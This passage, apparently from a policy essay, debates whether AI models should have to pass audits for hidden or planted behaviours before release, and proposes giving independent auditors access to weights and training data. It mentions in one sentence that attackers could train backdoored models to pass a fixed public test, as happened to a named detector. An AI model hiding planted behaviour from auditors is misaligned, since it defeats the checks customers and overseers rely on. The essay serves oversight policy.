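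The argument against requiring audits before release is that nobody knows what result should count as a pass. Most detectors have been tested on a few dozen models with artificial behaviours, and often on very few clean ones. A strict threshold could block harmless models, while a lenient one would let developers advertise a certificate that means little. Attackers could also train models to pass a fixed public test, and this kind of training was enough to defeat Khilar's detector. For someone who publishes a small adapter for free, even a modest audit could cost more than the training.

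These are good reasons not to require models to pass an audit yet, but they don't justify leaving customers without information. Lawmakers could start by requiring the largest developers to give independent auditors access to the weights and training data. The developers would also publish which searches they ran and how those searches performed on models with and without planted behaviors. Those results would provide the error rates needed to set a pass mark, which are still unknown.
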